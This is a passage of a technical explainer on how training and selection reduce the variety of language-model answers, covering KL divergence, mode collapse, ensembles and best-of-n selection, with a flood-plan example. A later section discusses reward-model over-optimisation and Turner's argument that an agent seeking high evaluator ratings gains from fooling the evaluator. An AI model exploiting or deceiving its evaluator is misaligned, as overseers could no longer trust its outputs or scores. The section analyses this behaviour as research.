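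The regions in that result need not match the kinds of plan. If levee plans have 70% of the probability, wetlands plans have 30%, and there are two members, giving each member one kind produces shares with an entropy of 0.88 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, so it has the lower loss. One member would get levee plans with 50% of the probability, and the other would get the remaining 20% and all the wetlands plans. A pair with one plan from each member would then include a wetlands plan 60% of the time, compared with 51% for two ordinary samples.

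Rare kinds of plan gain even less. If four members evenly split the plans of the flood model with 60% levees, 25% wetlands, 10% buyouts and 5% channels, one plan from each will include a channel between 18.5% and 20% of the time, depending on how they split them. Four ordinary samples include one 18.5% of the time. The four members together match the target exactly, so a set of one plan from each contains the same average number of channel plans as four ordinary samples.

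The proof assumes that each member can represent any distribution. Real members have limited capacity, and plans of the same kind are probably easier to learn together. The even split of the 70/30 data improves the loss by only 0.12 bits per plan, so ease of learning could well matter more than that gain. In Lee and colleagues' image test, most members specialised in certain classes. But the easiest division need not be the one the council cares about. When Letzelter, Malard and colleagues trained two members on image descriptions in English and French, the members specialised by language. Two members that described the same levee in different languages would have the full 1 bit of mutual information.

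### Forward and reverse KL

The direction of the KL divergence also affects which modes a model keeps. *Forward KL*, D(P‖Q), averages log(P/Q) over answers from the target, where P is the target distribution and Q is the model's. It becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to an answer the target can produce. Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL, because its loss is forward KL plus the target's entropy, which training can't change.

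*Reverse KL*, D(Q‖P), averages log(Q/P) over the model's own answers. A kind that the model never produces contributes nothing to that average. Its absence has a cost only because the remaining kinds must take up its share. If the model keeps a set of kinds S in their original proportions and drops the rest, then Q(x) = P(x)/P(S) for every plan it keeps, and

D(Q‖P) = −log P(S)

Dropping the 5% channel plans costs −log₂ 0.95 = 0.074 bits. Dropping everything except levees costs 0.74 bits.

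These formulas are the basis for the common statement that forward KL covers modes and reverse KL seeks one. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact version for modes that do not overlap and a model that can reproduce only one of them at a time. If the model reproduces mode j, the reverse KL is −log πⱼ, where πⱼ is that mode's share of the target. For the flood model, this is 0.74 bits for levees, 2 for wetlands, 3.3 for buyouts and 4.3 for the channel, so minimizing reverse KL selects levees. If an ensemble of such models were trained separately, every member would select levees.

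This argument doesn't apply to a model flexible enough to match the whole target. Reverse KL, like forward KL, is lowest when Q equals P, so minimizing it gives full coverage. Reaching that minimum can still be difficult, because developers usually estimate reverse KL from the model's own samples, and a kind that has become very rare in those samples provides almost no signal for making it more common again.

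Forward KL has its own drawback when the model is too simple. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) shows this by fitting a single bell curve to a target with several peaks. Reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while forward KL stretches it to cover them all. If half the engineers recommend a levee about one metre high and half recommend about five, forward KL centres the curve on three metres, which almost nobody recommended, so the council gets more plans but no more sound ones. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, a student of limited capacity can become too diffuse under forward KL.

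*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that reverse KL lowers a student's entropy only until the gap between student and teacher becomes too large, when it behaves like forward KL and raises the student's entropy above the teacher's. The paper's language-model experiments didn't show such a rise on average, though its analysis predicts one in some contexts. Reinforcement learning also changes the argument, because the reward changes which distribution is optimal for the model.

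### A guarantee for every mode

Both directions of KL are averages, so either can be small even when a model misses a mode. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a large central peak that holds 90% of the probability and two distant peaks with 5% each. A model of the central peak alone has a reverse KL of at most 0.16 bits, yet its probability of producing an answer near the side peaks is about one in a billion. Forward KL is large in this case, about 6.6 bits, but it can be small for milder failures. If a kind of answer should appear 1% of the time and the model produces it a thousand times too rarely, that adds less than 0.1 bits.

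Zhong and colleagues therefore ask for a *pointwise* guarantee. The mixture's probability g(x) must satisfy

g(x) ≥ ψ · p(x) for every x

where p(x) is the target probability and ψ is a constant between 0 and 1. No answer in the target can then become more than 1/ψ times rarer than it should be.

Their method trains the members one after another. Every example starts with a weight equal to its target probability, and the first member trains on the data with these weights. The algorithm then doubles the weight of each example that this member covers badly, meaning that the member gives it less than δ times its target probability. The next member trains on the reweighted data, and so on for T rounds. The final mixture picks each member equally often. If channel plans make up 0.5% of the data and the first five members miss them while covering everything else, their weight grows 32-fold and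 their share of the training data rises to about 14%. Missing them then hurts the next member's training objective much more than it did at the start.

A short argument shows why no example can be missed too often. Suppose every member covers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the weighted data it trained on. Doubling the rest multiplies the total weight by at most 1 + ε per round. An example with target probability p that m members have missed has a weight of 2ᵐp, which can't exceed the total. So 2ᵐp ≤ (1 + ε)ᵀ, and taking logarithms gives

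m/T ≤ ε/ln 2 + η, where η = log₂(1/p)/T

In all the other rounds the member gives the example at least δ times its target probability. Averaging over the members gives the guarantee:

ψ = δ · (1 − ε/ln 2 − η)

The remaining condition is on the quality of each member, which Zhong and colleagues measure by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If every member is within distance γ of the reweighted data it trained on, then ε is at most γ + 2δ.

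With γ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, Zhong and colleagues recommend a δ of about 1/4 and report that ψ is at least 1/30, but their formula gives about 1/32 at that setting. It gives about 1/16 at δ = 0.15. The number of members needed grows only with the logarithm of an example's rarity, but the constants are large. For a kind that makes up 5% of examples, η = 0.01 requires 433 members. With 44 members, η is about 0.1 and the best ψ is about 1/20.

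This guarantee is weak for the flood council. A ψ of 1/20 guarantees the channel only 0.25% of the pool, and at that rate a set of 100 plans would not include it 78% of the time, compared with 0.6% for an accurate single model. The guarantee protects against losing a mode altogether. Actual results can be better than the bound. With 30 image generators, the method produced a very rare class at about a fifth of its frequency in the data, while the competing methods produced no convincing examples.

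The quality condition is hard to meet for long texts, because two language models that differ slightly at every word can be far apart in total variation over whole plans. It is easier to meet if x stands for a kind of plan rather than its exact wording, and the same proof applies. But somebody must first sort the training plans into kinds, and a developer who has done that could simply train one member on each kind. Neither approach can produce a kind of plan that is missing from the training data, since a target probability of zero stays zero however often the algorithm doubles it.

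## Formal analysis: what a learned score does to variety in training and selection

Winner-takes-all training and mixtures are meant to match the spread of answers in the training data. Reinforcement learning favours answers that score well with a reward model, so its target is a different spread. Best-of-n selection then uses a judge's scores to choose from the finished pool. In simple cases, a little algebra shows how much variety each step removes.

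### The distribution that reinforcement learning aims for

With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning looks for the model π that maximises

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · D(π‖π_ref)

Here R(y) is the score of answer y, E is the average over the model's own answers, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. (Logarithms are natural from here on.) The solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

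where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this in a few lines. The logarithm of π*(y) is log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β − log Z, and putting it into the definition of KL divergence gives

D(π‖π*) = D(π‖π_ref) − E[R(y)]/β + log Z = log Z − J(π)/β

Rearranging gives J(π) = β · [log Z − D(π‖π*)]. Z doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative. J is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

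Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a levee plan and a wetlands plan, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.1, the levee plan becomes e¹ = 2.7 times as likely as the wetlands plan, a split of 73% to 27%. At β = 0.02, the factor is e⁵ = 148, and the split is 99.3% to 0.7%. The 0.1 difference could easily be an error in the reward model, but it has the same effect as a real difference in quality.

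If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as the reference odds. A levee plan that starts out four times as likely as a wetlands plan with the same score is still four times as likely at the end, whatever the value of β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from these two facts that collapse is often the correct solution to the training problem. At β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, a score difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. More computing power or a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to that collapsed solution.

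If the rarer plan has the higher score, β determines which of the two is more likely. They are equally likely when the difference in score equals β times the logarithm of the reference odds. If the odds are 4 to 1 against the wetlands plan and it scores 0.1 higher, this happens at β = 0.1/ln 4 = 0.072. The wetlands plan's probability is 29% at β = 0.2 and 97% at β = 0.02. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a simulation with two high-scoring modes. The formula predicted that the more likely mode would change at β = 0.132, and in the trained model it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

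They also analysed a penalty that uses forward KL. Its optimum is β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than every score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the two equally likely plans scored 1.0 and 0.9, the formulas give the lower-scoring plan these shares:

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.5% |

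Forward KL slows the loss of variety considerably but does not stop it, and it also leaves the odds between equally scored answers unchanged. *Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes the loss to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. Its remedy approximates forward KL but also builds a new target distribution from each group of sampled answers, so an improvement could come from the new target rather than from the direction of the divergence.

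### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) prove in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, then so does π*, because an exponential is always positive. They conclude that a penalised model cannot collapse, which seems to contradict the analysis so far.

The proof is correct, but it uses a much weaker idea of collapse. Coverage requires each kind of plan to appear often enough to be useful, and the proof sets no minimum frequency. A wetlands plan with a 0.7% share is still possible, but a pool of 100 plans would lack it about half the time. At β = 0.01, its share would be about 0.005%, and fewer than one in 200 such pools would include it.

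Juneja and colleagues note that the distribution concentrates on the best-scoring answers as the penalty weight approaches zero. They trained with a weight of 0.01 on the penalty and the same weight on an entropy bonus. With both terms, the exponent is the difference in expected reward divided by 0.02. Between two otherwise equally likely answers, a difference of 1 gives odds of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ to 1.

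### Changing the reward to keep good answers equally likely

The odds formula also suggests a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues call theirs *mode anchored reward augmentation*, or MARA. It works on each batch of answers that the model produces in training:

1. Choose a score threshold τ above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers, find the one that the reference model considers most likely, and call it the anchor z.
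3. Replace the score of every good answer y with R(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
4. Leave the other scores alone and train as usual.

The extra term exactly cancels the reference model's preference. If β = 0.1 and the reference model favors one plan over another by 4 to 1, the rarer plan gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139, which multiplies its probability by 4. At the optimum, all good answers are equally likely. Differences in score above the threshold no longer count, which suits the flood council because its job is to weigh good plans against each other.

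MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, but the council cares about kinds of plan. If the model can write a sound levee plan in 900 ways and a sound wetlands plan in 100, and each text is equally likely, 90% of the sound plans it generates will still be levee plans. The bonus also rewards unusual wording just as it rewards an unusual idea.

In the simplest of their three tests, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

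The second test used open-ended chat requests and a reward model. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, two standard algorithms that compare each answer with others sampled for the same request.

| Training | Training reward | Reward from a second model | Word variety (EAD) | Embedding variety | Kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
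| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.4 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.3 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA kept the quality and clearly increased the variety of wording, but embedding variety did not recover. The count of kinds has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows much sign of a real gain in kinds. These results are roughly what one would expect from a method that equalises texts.

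The third test was a search for drug molecules, in which MARA modified the rewards of an existing algorithm called REINVENT. With this change, REINVENT found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules across two tasks and two score thresholds. But the number with substantially different structures was no higher in three of the four comparisons and fell from 67 to 59 in the other.

### How training can lose equally good answers

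In the experiment with 1 and 2, both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps the odds they had in the starting model. The formula therefore doesn't explain why nearly every run lost one of the numbers, unless the starting model almost never wrote 2.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They study a simplified model with one adjustable number for each outcome and no KL penalty. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, and its reward exceeds the current average by aᵢ, then

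d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

A common outcome appears in more samples and so gets a larger push, even if a rarer one is just as good. Suppose a model writes sound levee plans 40% of the time, sound wetlands plans 10% of the time and unsound plans the other 50%. If sound plans earn 1 and unsound plans earn 0, both sound kinds start 0.5 above the average, so the levee term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the wetlands term is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Solving the equation shows that when unsound plans have fallen to 1%, levee plans make up 96% and wetlands plans 3%. The ratio of levee to wetlands plans has then risen from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1, although both kinds are equally good.

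A KL penalty changes the objective, and the best solution then has odds of 4 to 1 again. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they call collapse inevitable with or without a penalty. But a weak penalty pulls the model back only weakly, and developers may stop training long before it has much effect.

Chance can reduce variety further. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, represent planning as finding a path through a network of 100 points. They prove that with pass-or-fail rewards and without a KL penalty, each update is the same as ordinary training on the correct paths the model just produced. If 16 correct flood plans happen to include one wetlands plan instead of the expected three, the model learns the lower share and draws its next batch from there, and nothing in the training corrects the drop.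 In their analysis, variety kept falling after the model had reached 100% accuracy on its training problems. A KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. Being common then no longer brings a larger push, and the training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

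pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ

Plans scored 1.0 and 0.9 end up with probabilities of 53% and 47%. *Generative flow networks* aim for the same distribution by a different method, building an answer step by step and treating probability like water flowing through pipes. The flow into each unfinished answer must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished answer must equal its reward. Choosing each step at random, with probability proportional to its flow, then produces each answer in proportion to its reward. Sinha and colleagues point out that such methods usually need extra networks or special training objectives, whereas theirs rescales the rewards and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged.

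Proportionality works only if no reward is negative, and the result depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to both scores in the example would move the split from 53/47 to almost exactly 50/50, but would not change the KL-penalised optimum. Mediocre answers can also fill most of the pool if there are enough of them. With four kinds of plan that score 1.0 and 20 kinds that score 0.3, the lower-scoring kinds make up 60% of the pool.

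In practice, the method estimates each outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in a group of samples. On HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with several valid answers each, it recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid answers in three domains. GRPO recovered 16%, 32% and 10%, and FlowRL, which adapts flow networks to language models, did about as badly. The group has to be large enough for the counts to be reliable. With four samples per group, the method recovered 18% of the valid answers in the first domain, barely more than GRPO.

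The method's results on drug molecules are harder to interpret. REINVENT, the baseline, found only one molecule above the lower threshold in one task after 5,000 evaluations. When GX-Chen and colleagues tested REINVENT on the same two tasks, it needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 such molecules. The set-ups evidently differed, and a weak baseline may account for much of the reported gain.

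For flood plans, someone must also decide which texts count as the same outcome. That takes more work than MARA, but it applies the correction to kinds of plan, which is where the council needs it. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment on a grid, where 35 paths led to one destination and 7 led to another that was equally good. After training with GRPO, almost all the paths taken led to the first destination. Their method reached both about equally often, though by only a few of the paths to each.

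### Pass-or-fail rewards and limited models

Many developers train on rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman shows that without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer and one that varies among all the correct answers both get an average reward of 1. A KL penalty breaks the tie. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. The correct answers keep their original proportions, so if the reference model produced a good range of sound plans, the filtered model would too.

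The result assumes that the model can represent any distribution. A language model writes one word at a time, so to spread probability correctly over every sound plan, it must coordinate its choices wherever plans diverge. Memorising one sound plan is far easier. When β is small, a slight gain in correctness outweighs any loss of variety, so the optimiser moves towards the few answers the model can reliably get right.

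Dymetman's example is small enough to compute exactly. A model writes strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model generates each symbol using only the previous one, so it can't use the first symbol when it generates the last. It can still produce correct strings by repeating one symbol. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six correct strings other than 000, 111 and 222.

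Dymetman notes that the same limited model could have come much closer to the filtered distribution. But the version that comes closest, measured by forward KL, is correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% before training, so a developer who wants correct answers would have good reason to reject it. In this example, the model could keep much of the variety only by also giving wrong answers. A more capable model avoids that limit, but Dymetman found that exact gradient descent could still collapse at small β even when the model could represent the filtered distribution.

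### Choosing five plans from 100

Selection can remove variety even when training leaves the pool balanced. Suppose a pool has 50 plans of type A and 50 of type B, and people find the two types equally good. The judge's scores for each type follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the judge adds a fixed amount to every type A plan's score. Best-of-n selection keeps the five plans with the highest scores.

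With a bias of half a standard deviation, 5% of the pool scores above a cutoff set 1.95 standard deviations above B's average. About 7.4% of A plans and 2.6% of B plans clear it, so B makes up 2.6/(7.4 + 2.6) = 26% of the shortlist. With a bias of one standard deviation, the cutoff for the same 5% is 2.34 standard deviations above B's average, and B makes up about 10% of the shortlist.

| Bias towards A | B's average share of the top five | Chance of no B plan at all |
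|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 26% | 21% |
| 1 standard deviation | 10% | 59% |

These figures assume that scores are independent, that the bias is the same for every A plan, and that scores for both types are equally spread. Even if the judge has no bias on average, B gets only about 20% of the shortlist when scores for A are 1.5 times as spread out as scores for B, because the highest scores then go mostly to A plans.

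A bigger pool makes the imbalance worse. With 1,000 plans and a bias of one standard deviation, B's share of the top five falls to about 4%. The effects of training and selection also compound. If training has reduced B to 27% of the pool, a bias of half a standard deviation reduces it to about 11% of the shortlist. Taking the best-scoring plans from each type separately would remove the effect of a fixed bias, but only if someone has sorted the plans into types.

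Selection can only return a plan that is in the pool, so choosing the best of 100 makes any particular plan at most 100 times as likely as it was in a single draw. Training has no such limit, and reinforcement learning at β = 0.001 can multiply the odds of one plan over another by 10⁴³ when their scores differ by 0.1.

### When a varied pool helps bad plans

Variety also has a drawback when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains an impressive but false claim that earns it the top score. A pool of 100 plans has a 9.5% chance of including at least one such plan. If a more varied generator writes them ten times as often, the chance rises to 63%, and best-of-n selection will pick one whenever the pool contains any.

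The danger comes entirely from the judge's errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a judge that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n selection, whatever model supplies the pool. Ordinary random error reduces the benefit of selection but doesn't reverse it. If quality and error follow independent bell curves with equal spread, the plan the judge picks from 100 is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical plan, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge. The average quality of the chosen plan also keeps rising as the pool grows, and it can fall only if errors dominate among the highest scores.

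*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works out such a case exactly. Its judge overrates some rare, poor answers. As n grows, the true quality of the selected answer first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, because the judge picks good answers. Quality then falls towards 0.10 as the worst of the overrated answers begins to appear in most pools. With a second judge, whose largest error favours an answer that is already common, quality declines from the start. A narrow pool is therefore no protection if the judge overrates what the model usually writes.

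Experiments with language models show the same rise and fall. *Reward-model over-optimisation* is the usual name for it, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold one. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

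R = d · (α − γd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and γ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2γ) and then declines. Over-optimisation also occurred with reinforcement learning.

The peak can come at a small n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which results got worse once n exceeded 16, with a judge trained on 25% wrong labels. By that standard, a pool of 100 flood plans could be too large. But these experiments enlarged the pool without separately varying its diversity. A larger pool contains more rare answers, so the results support the danger of variety, but only indirectly.

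Some of the proposed protections work against variety. Regularised best-of-n selection penalises answers for departing from the reference model, which disadvantages rare kinds of plan. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes pessimism, which lowers less trustworthy scores. If a judge is least reliable on unfamiliar plans, those plans will lose the most. The same conflict appears in training, where *SAGE* (2026) notes that weakening the KL penalty can widen coverage but often leads to models that exploit the reward. MARA has a similar weakness because it raises every rare answer that scores above the threshold, including those the judge has overrated.

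A shortlist offers some protection against false claims that a single winner doesn't. If one of five plans rests on a false claim, the council can reject that plan and still have four to choose from. This works only if someone recognises the claim as false and the other four plans don't rest on it too.

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner objected more broadly to building agents that aim to find plans an evaluator will rate highly. Such an agent benefits as much from a plan that fools the evaluator as from a good plan. As it gets better at searching, it also gets better at finding the evaluator's mistakes, so the evaluator has to be increasingly hard to fool. Turner thought it better for an agent to care about the outcome itself.

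One reply is that the generator in the flood example needn't be such an agent. If it writes plans without training on the judge's scores, it exploits the judge only by accident, and selecting from 100 plans can make any exploit at most 100 times as frequent. The reply fails if developers have trained the generator against the same judge or one with similar errors. Training at β = 0.02 makes a plan that the reward model overrates by 0.3 e¹⁵, or about three million, times as likely as an equally good plan that started with the same probability. The pool would then be full of plans that exploit the judge before selection began.

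## Training experiments: ensembles and language models trained to give different answers

### Image classifiers that divide the labels

In winner-takes-all training, only the ensemble member that fits an example best learns from it, so the members should specialise. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) tested this with four small neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships, trucks and cats. They reported *oracle accuracy*, the share of test images that at least one member labels correctly. A judge that always picked the best of the four answers would reach this accuracy.

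| Training | Each member alone | Members' predictions averaged | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, on all the data | 77% | 80.7% | 89.8% |
| Winner-takes-all | 19–27% | 28.4% | 93.1% |

The specialists split the ten classes among themselves with almost no overlap, although no one had assigned the classes. Their individual accuracies add up to 98%, only 5 points more than the oracle accuracy, so two specialists rarely got the same image right.

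The gain depends entirely on the judge. A network that has specialised in ships and trucks still has to label an image of a cat. Averaging the four networks' predictions gave only 28% accuracy, so their confidence did little to distinguish a specialist's answer from a guess. Oracle accuracy also gives credit for blind guessing. Ten networks that each gave every image one fixed label, different for each network, would score 100% without using the images.

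A developer can also assign the classes to ensemble members before training. In 100 trials, Lee and colleagues split the ten classes among the four members at random and trained each member on its own share. Oracle accuracy averaged 91.8% and ranged from 87.6% to 94.7%. On average, a random split gave about 60% of the improvement from winner-takes-all training, and the best splits beat it. This gives some support to the simple approach of sorting flood plans into kinds and training one member on each.

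Larger networks did no better than an ordinary ensemble when trained this way from scratch. Each member learned from only a fraction of each batch of images, which made its updates noisy. Starting from trained networks and combining several batches per update solved the problem. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, this raised the oracle accuracy of five members from 70.5% to 74.7%, while their average individual accuracy fell from 57.2% to 46.5%. Even when the five members started as identical copies of one network, oracle accuracy rose from 56.9% to 72.7% after 3,000 training steps. This is relevant to language models because their ensembles also usually start as near-copies.

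In 2016, Lee and colleagues applied the method to writing captions for photographs. They scored each caption by its overlap with human captions of the same image, and counted only the best caption in each set. Five members with winner-takes-all training scored 0.922 and used 15,427 different four-word sequences, compared with 0.831 and 10,297 for five members trained separately. For one surfing photograph, four separately trained members all produced the same sentence, while four members with winner-takes-all training produced four different sentences, two of which differed only by the word "is".

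A single ordinary model scored higher still on quality when it used *beam search*, which writes several captions in parallel and keeps the likeliest partial captions at each step. It scored 0.943 for five captions, but used fewer four-word sequences (12,920) than the specialists. The specialists scored higher when each method produced only two, three or four captions.

### Several adapters on one language model

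Letzelter and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applied winner-takes-all training to language models with billions of weights. Each member of their ensemble is a small adapter on one shared, frozen model.

Their first test used data whose modes they knew exactly. Each training sequence had 32 symbols, all 1s and 2s. Half the sequences came from each of two *Markov chains*, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. In the first chain, a 1 has a 20% chance of being followed by a 2, and a 2 has a 90% chance of being followed by a 1. In the second, these chances are 80% and 25%.

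A tiny language model with one adapter and ordinary training learned roughly the average of the two chains. By the paper's formula, that average is about 34% and 38%, which matches neither chain. With two adapters and winner-takes-all training, each adapter learned one chain.

A single model can avoid blending the chains, though, because it can often identify which chain it is continuing after a few symbols. In a second run with different chains, the single adapter's loss dropped in a distinct step, which Letzelter and colleagues interpret as the model starting to use more context. A plan provides far more context than a few symbols, so a model that has written a page about wetlands will probably continue with wetlands. For plans, separate members probably help mainly by each contributing a plan, and less by preventing blends.

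The largest tests used Qwen2-Audio, a model with 8.4 billion weights, to describe sound clips from two collections, AudioCaps and Clotho. Five adapters each wrote one caption per clip. The main comparison was with a single adapter using *diverse beam search*, which writes captions in parallel and penalises a caption for using the same word at the same position as an earlier caption.

Quality in these tests is the SPIDEr score of the best caption in each set. SPIDEr compares a caption's phrases, and the objects and relations it mentions, with captions that people wrote. The measure of variety is the average overlap in word sequences between each caption and the other four, so lower numbers mean more varied wording. The number of beams, or partial captions in progress at once, indicates how much computing is used. The single adapter in this table has as many trainable weights as one of the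 five.

| Method | Beams | AudioCaps overlap | AudioCaps quality | Clotho overlap | Clotho quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, diverse beam search | 5 | 0.403 | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.425 |
| Five adapters | 5 | 0.397 | 0.680 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| One adapter, ordinary beam search | 25 | 0.732 | 0.683 | 0.759 | 0.407 |
| Five adapters | 25 | 0.423 | 0.716 | 0.478 | 0.443 |

With five beams, the five adapters are slightly better on AudioCaps and the single adapter is slightly better on Clotho. The ensemble is clearly better with 25 beams, because the extra computation improves each caption without making the captions much more alike. Diverse beam search got worse on Clotho with larger beams. Giving the single adapter as many trainable weights as all five together didn't close the gap. With diverse beam search and five beams, the added weights raised quality on AudioCaps from 0.667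 to 0.672 but lowered it on Clotho from 0.425 to 0.414.

The ensemble's advantage nearly disappears with random sampling, which the flood council would probably use instead of beam search to generate its pool of 100 plans. With one common sampling method, the single adapter scored 0.563 on AudioCaps and the five adapters scored 0.569. On Clotho the single adapter scored slightly higher, 0.330 against 0.325. The ensemble's captions still overlapped a little less in both collections.

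Letzelter and colleagues also varied how much the losing members learn. When all five members learned equally from every example, as in an ordinary ensemble, their captions for AudioCaps were almost identical, with an overlap of 0.963, and the best of the five scored 0.508 for quality. When the losing members shared 5% of the training, overlap fell to 0.491 and quality rose to 0.728. Lowering the temperature too slowly in annealed training had a similar effect to equal learning, with an overlap of 0.830 and a quality of 0.610. These results support the formal argument that ensemble members stay alike unless something in training drives them apart.

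On photographs that contain writing, the method produced better but less varied captions than the other methods. Each method generated three captions using LLaVA 1.6, a model with 7.1 billion weights. The best caption from the three adapters scored 0.955, compared with 0.926 for a design that blends several adapters at every word and uses diverse beam search. The captions from the three adapters also overlapped more, at 0.520 compared with 0.421.

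In the bilingual experiment, half the images had French captions, and two members specialised by language. The French captions scored 0.464 for quality, compared with 0.411 for a single adapter, but the English captions scored 0.722, compared with 0.756. The single adapter sometimes wrote two English captions and no French one.

The translation test used ALMA-7B, a language model for translation, with three adapters and 500 English sentences that each had ten German reference translations. Letzelter and colleagues report that the method balanced quality and diversity. One of their examples shows that some of the variety can come from errors. The English sentence begins "As Reuters first reported in July", and two of the three adapters began their translations with "Als", which here means "when". The single-adapter model used the correct word, "Wie", in two of its three translations.

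Every training example passes through all the members, so five adapters multiply the number of texts to process in each batch by five. Memory use grows much less, because the members share the frozen model and the adapters are small. The audio experiments ran on one graphics processor and the image experiments on up to eight. The whole project, including failed experiments, took about 25,000 processor-hours, mostly on Nvidia H100s.

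### Rewarding one model for a varied set

A developer can also reward a single model for variety among its own answers. One relatively simple way is to change the examples in *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes Diverse Preference Optimization, a version by Jack Lanchantin and colleagues that selects the most diverse of the high-scoring candidates. Suppose three levee plans score 8.1, 8.0 and 7.9, a wetlands plan scores 7.6, and all four count as high-scoring. The method could then prefer the wetlands plan, while always choosing the top score would favour a levee plan.

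The result depends on what counts as diverse. According to the same paper, Lanchantin and colleagues used features such as how probable an answer is or which words it contains. A levee plan written in unusual words could therefore be chosen over the wetlands plan.

The paper's own method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), is meant to reward differences in meaning. It scores a set of answers together, whereas MARA and inverse probability scaling, discussed earlier, adjust each answer's reward for how common that answer is. For each prompt, the model writes k answers, and an embedding model turns each one into a vector of length 1. The similarities of all pairs form a k × k matrix L. The diversity score is the *determinant* of L, which equals the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span.

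For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is

det L = 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

Two unrelated answers score 1, two answers with a similarity of 0.8 score 0.36, and two copies score 0. In a larger set, a single pair of copies makes the determinant zero, because a copied vector adds no volume. A set with two copies of a levee plan and one unrelated wetlands plan therefore scores 0, although its mean pairwise distance is 0.67.

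The researchers illustrated the difference by training models to recommend a city to visit, then sampling each model 100 times. With an ordinary reward, the model kept recommending the same city. With mean pairwise distance as the diversity reward, it mostly recommended two major cities. The determinant produced the widest range. This experiment is the clearest evidence that DQO can produce more kinds of answer, because each city is easy to count as a separate option.

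A determinant of zero causes trouble in training, because DQO uses its logarithm and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The working version therefore adds 1 to every entry on the diagonal. Its objective is

Σ r(yᵢ) + α · log det(L + I) − β · D(π‖π_ref)

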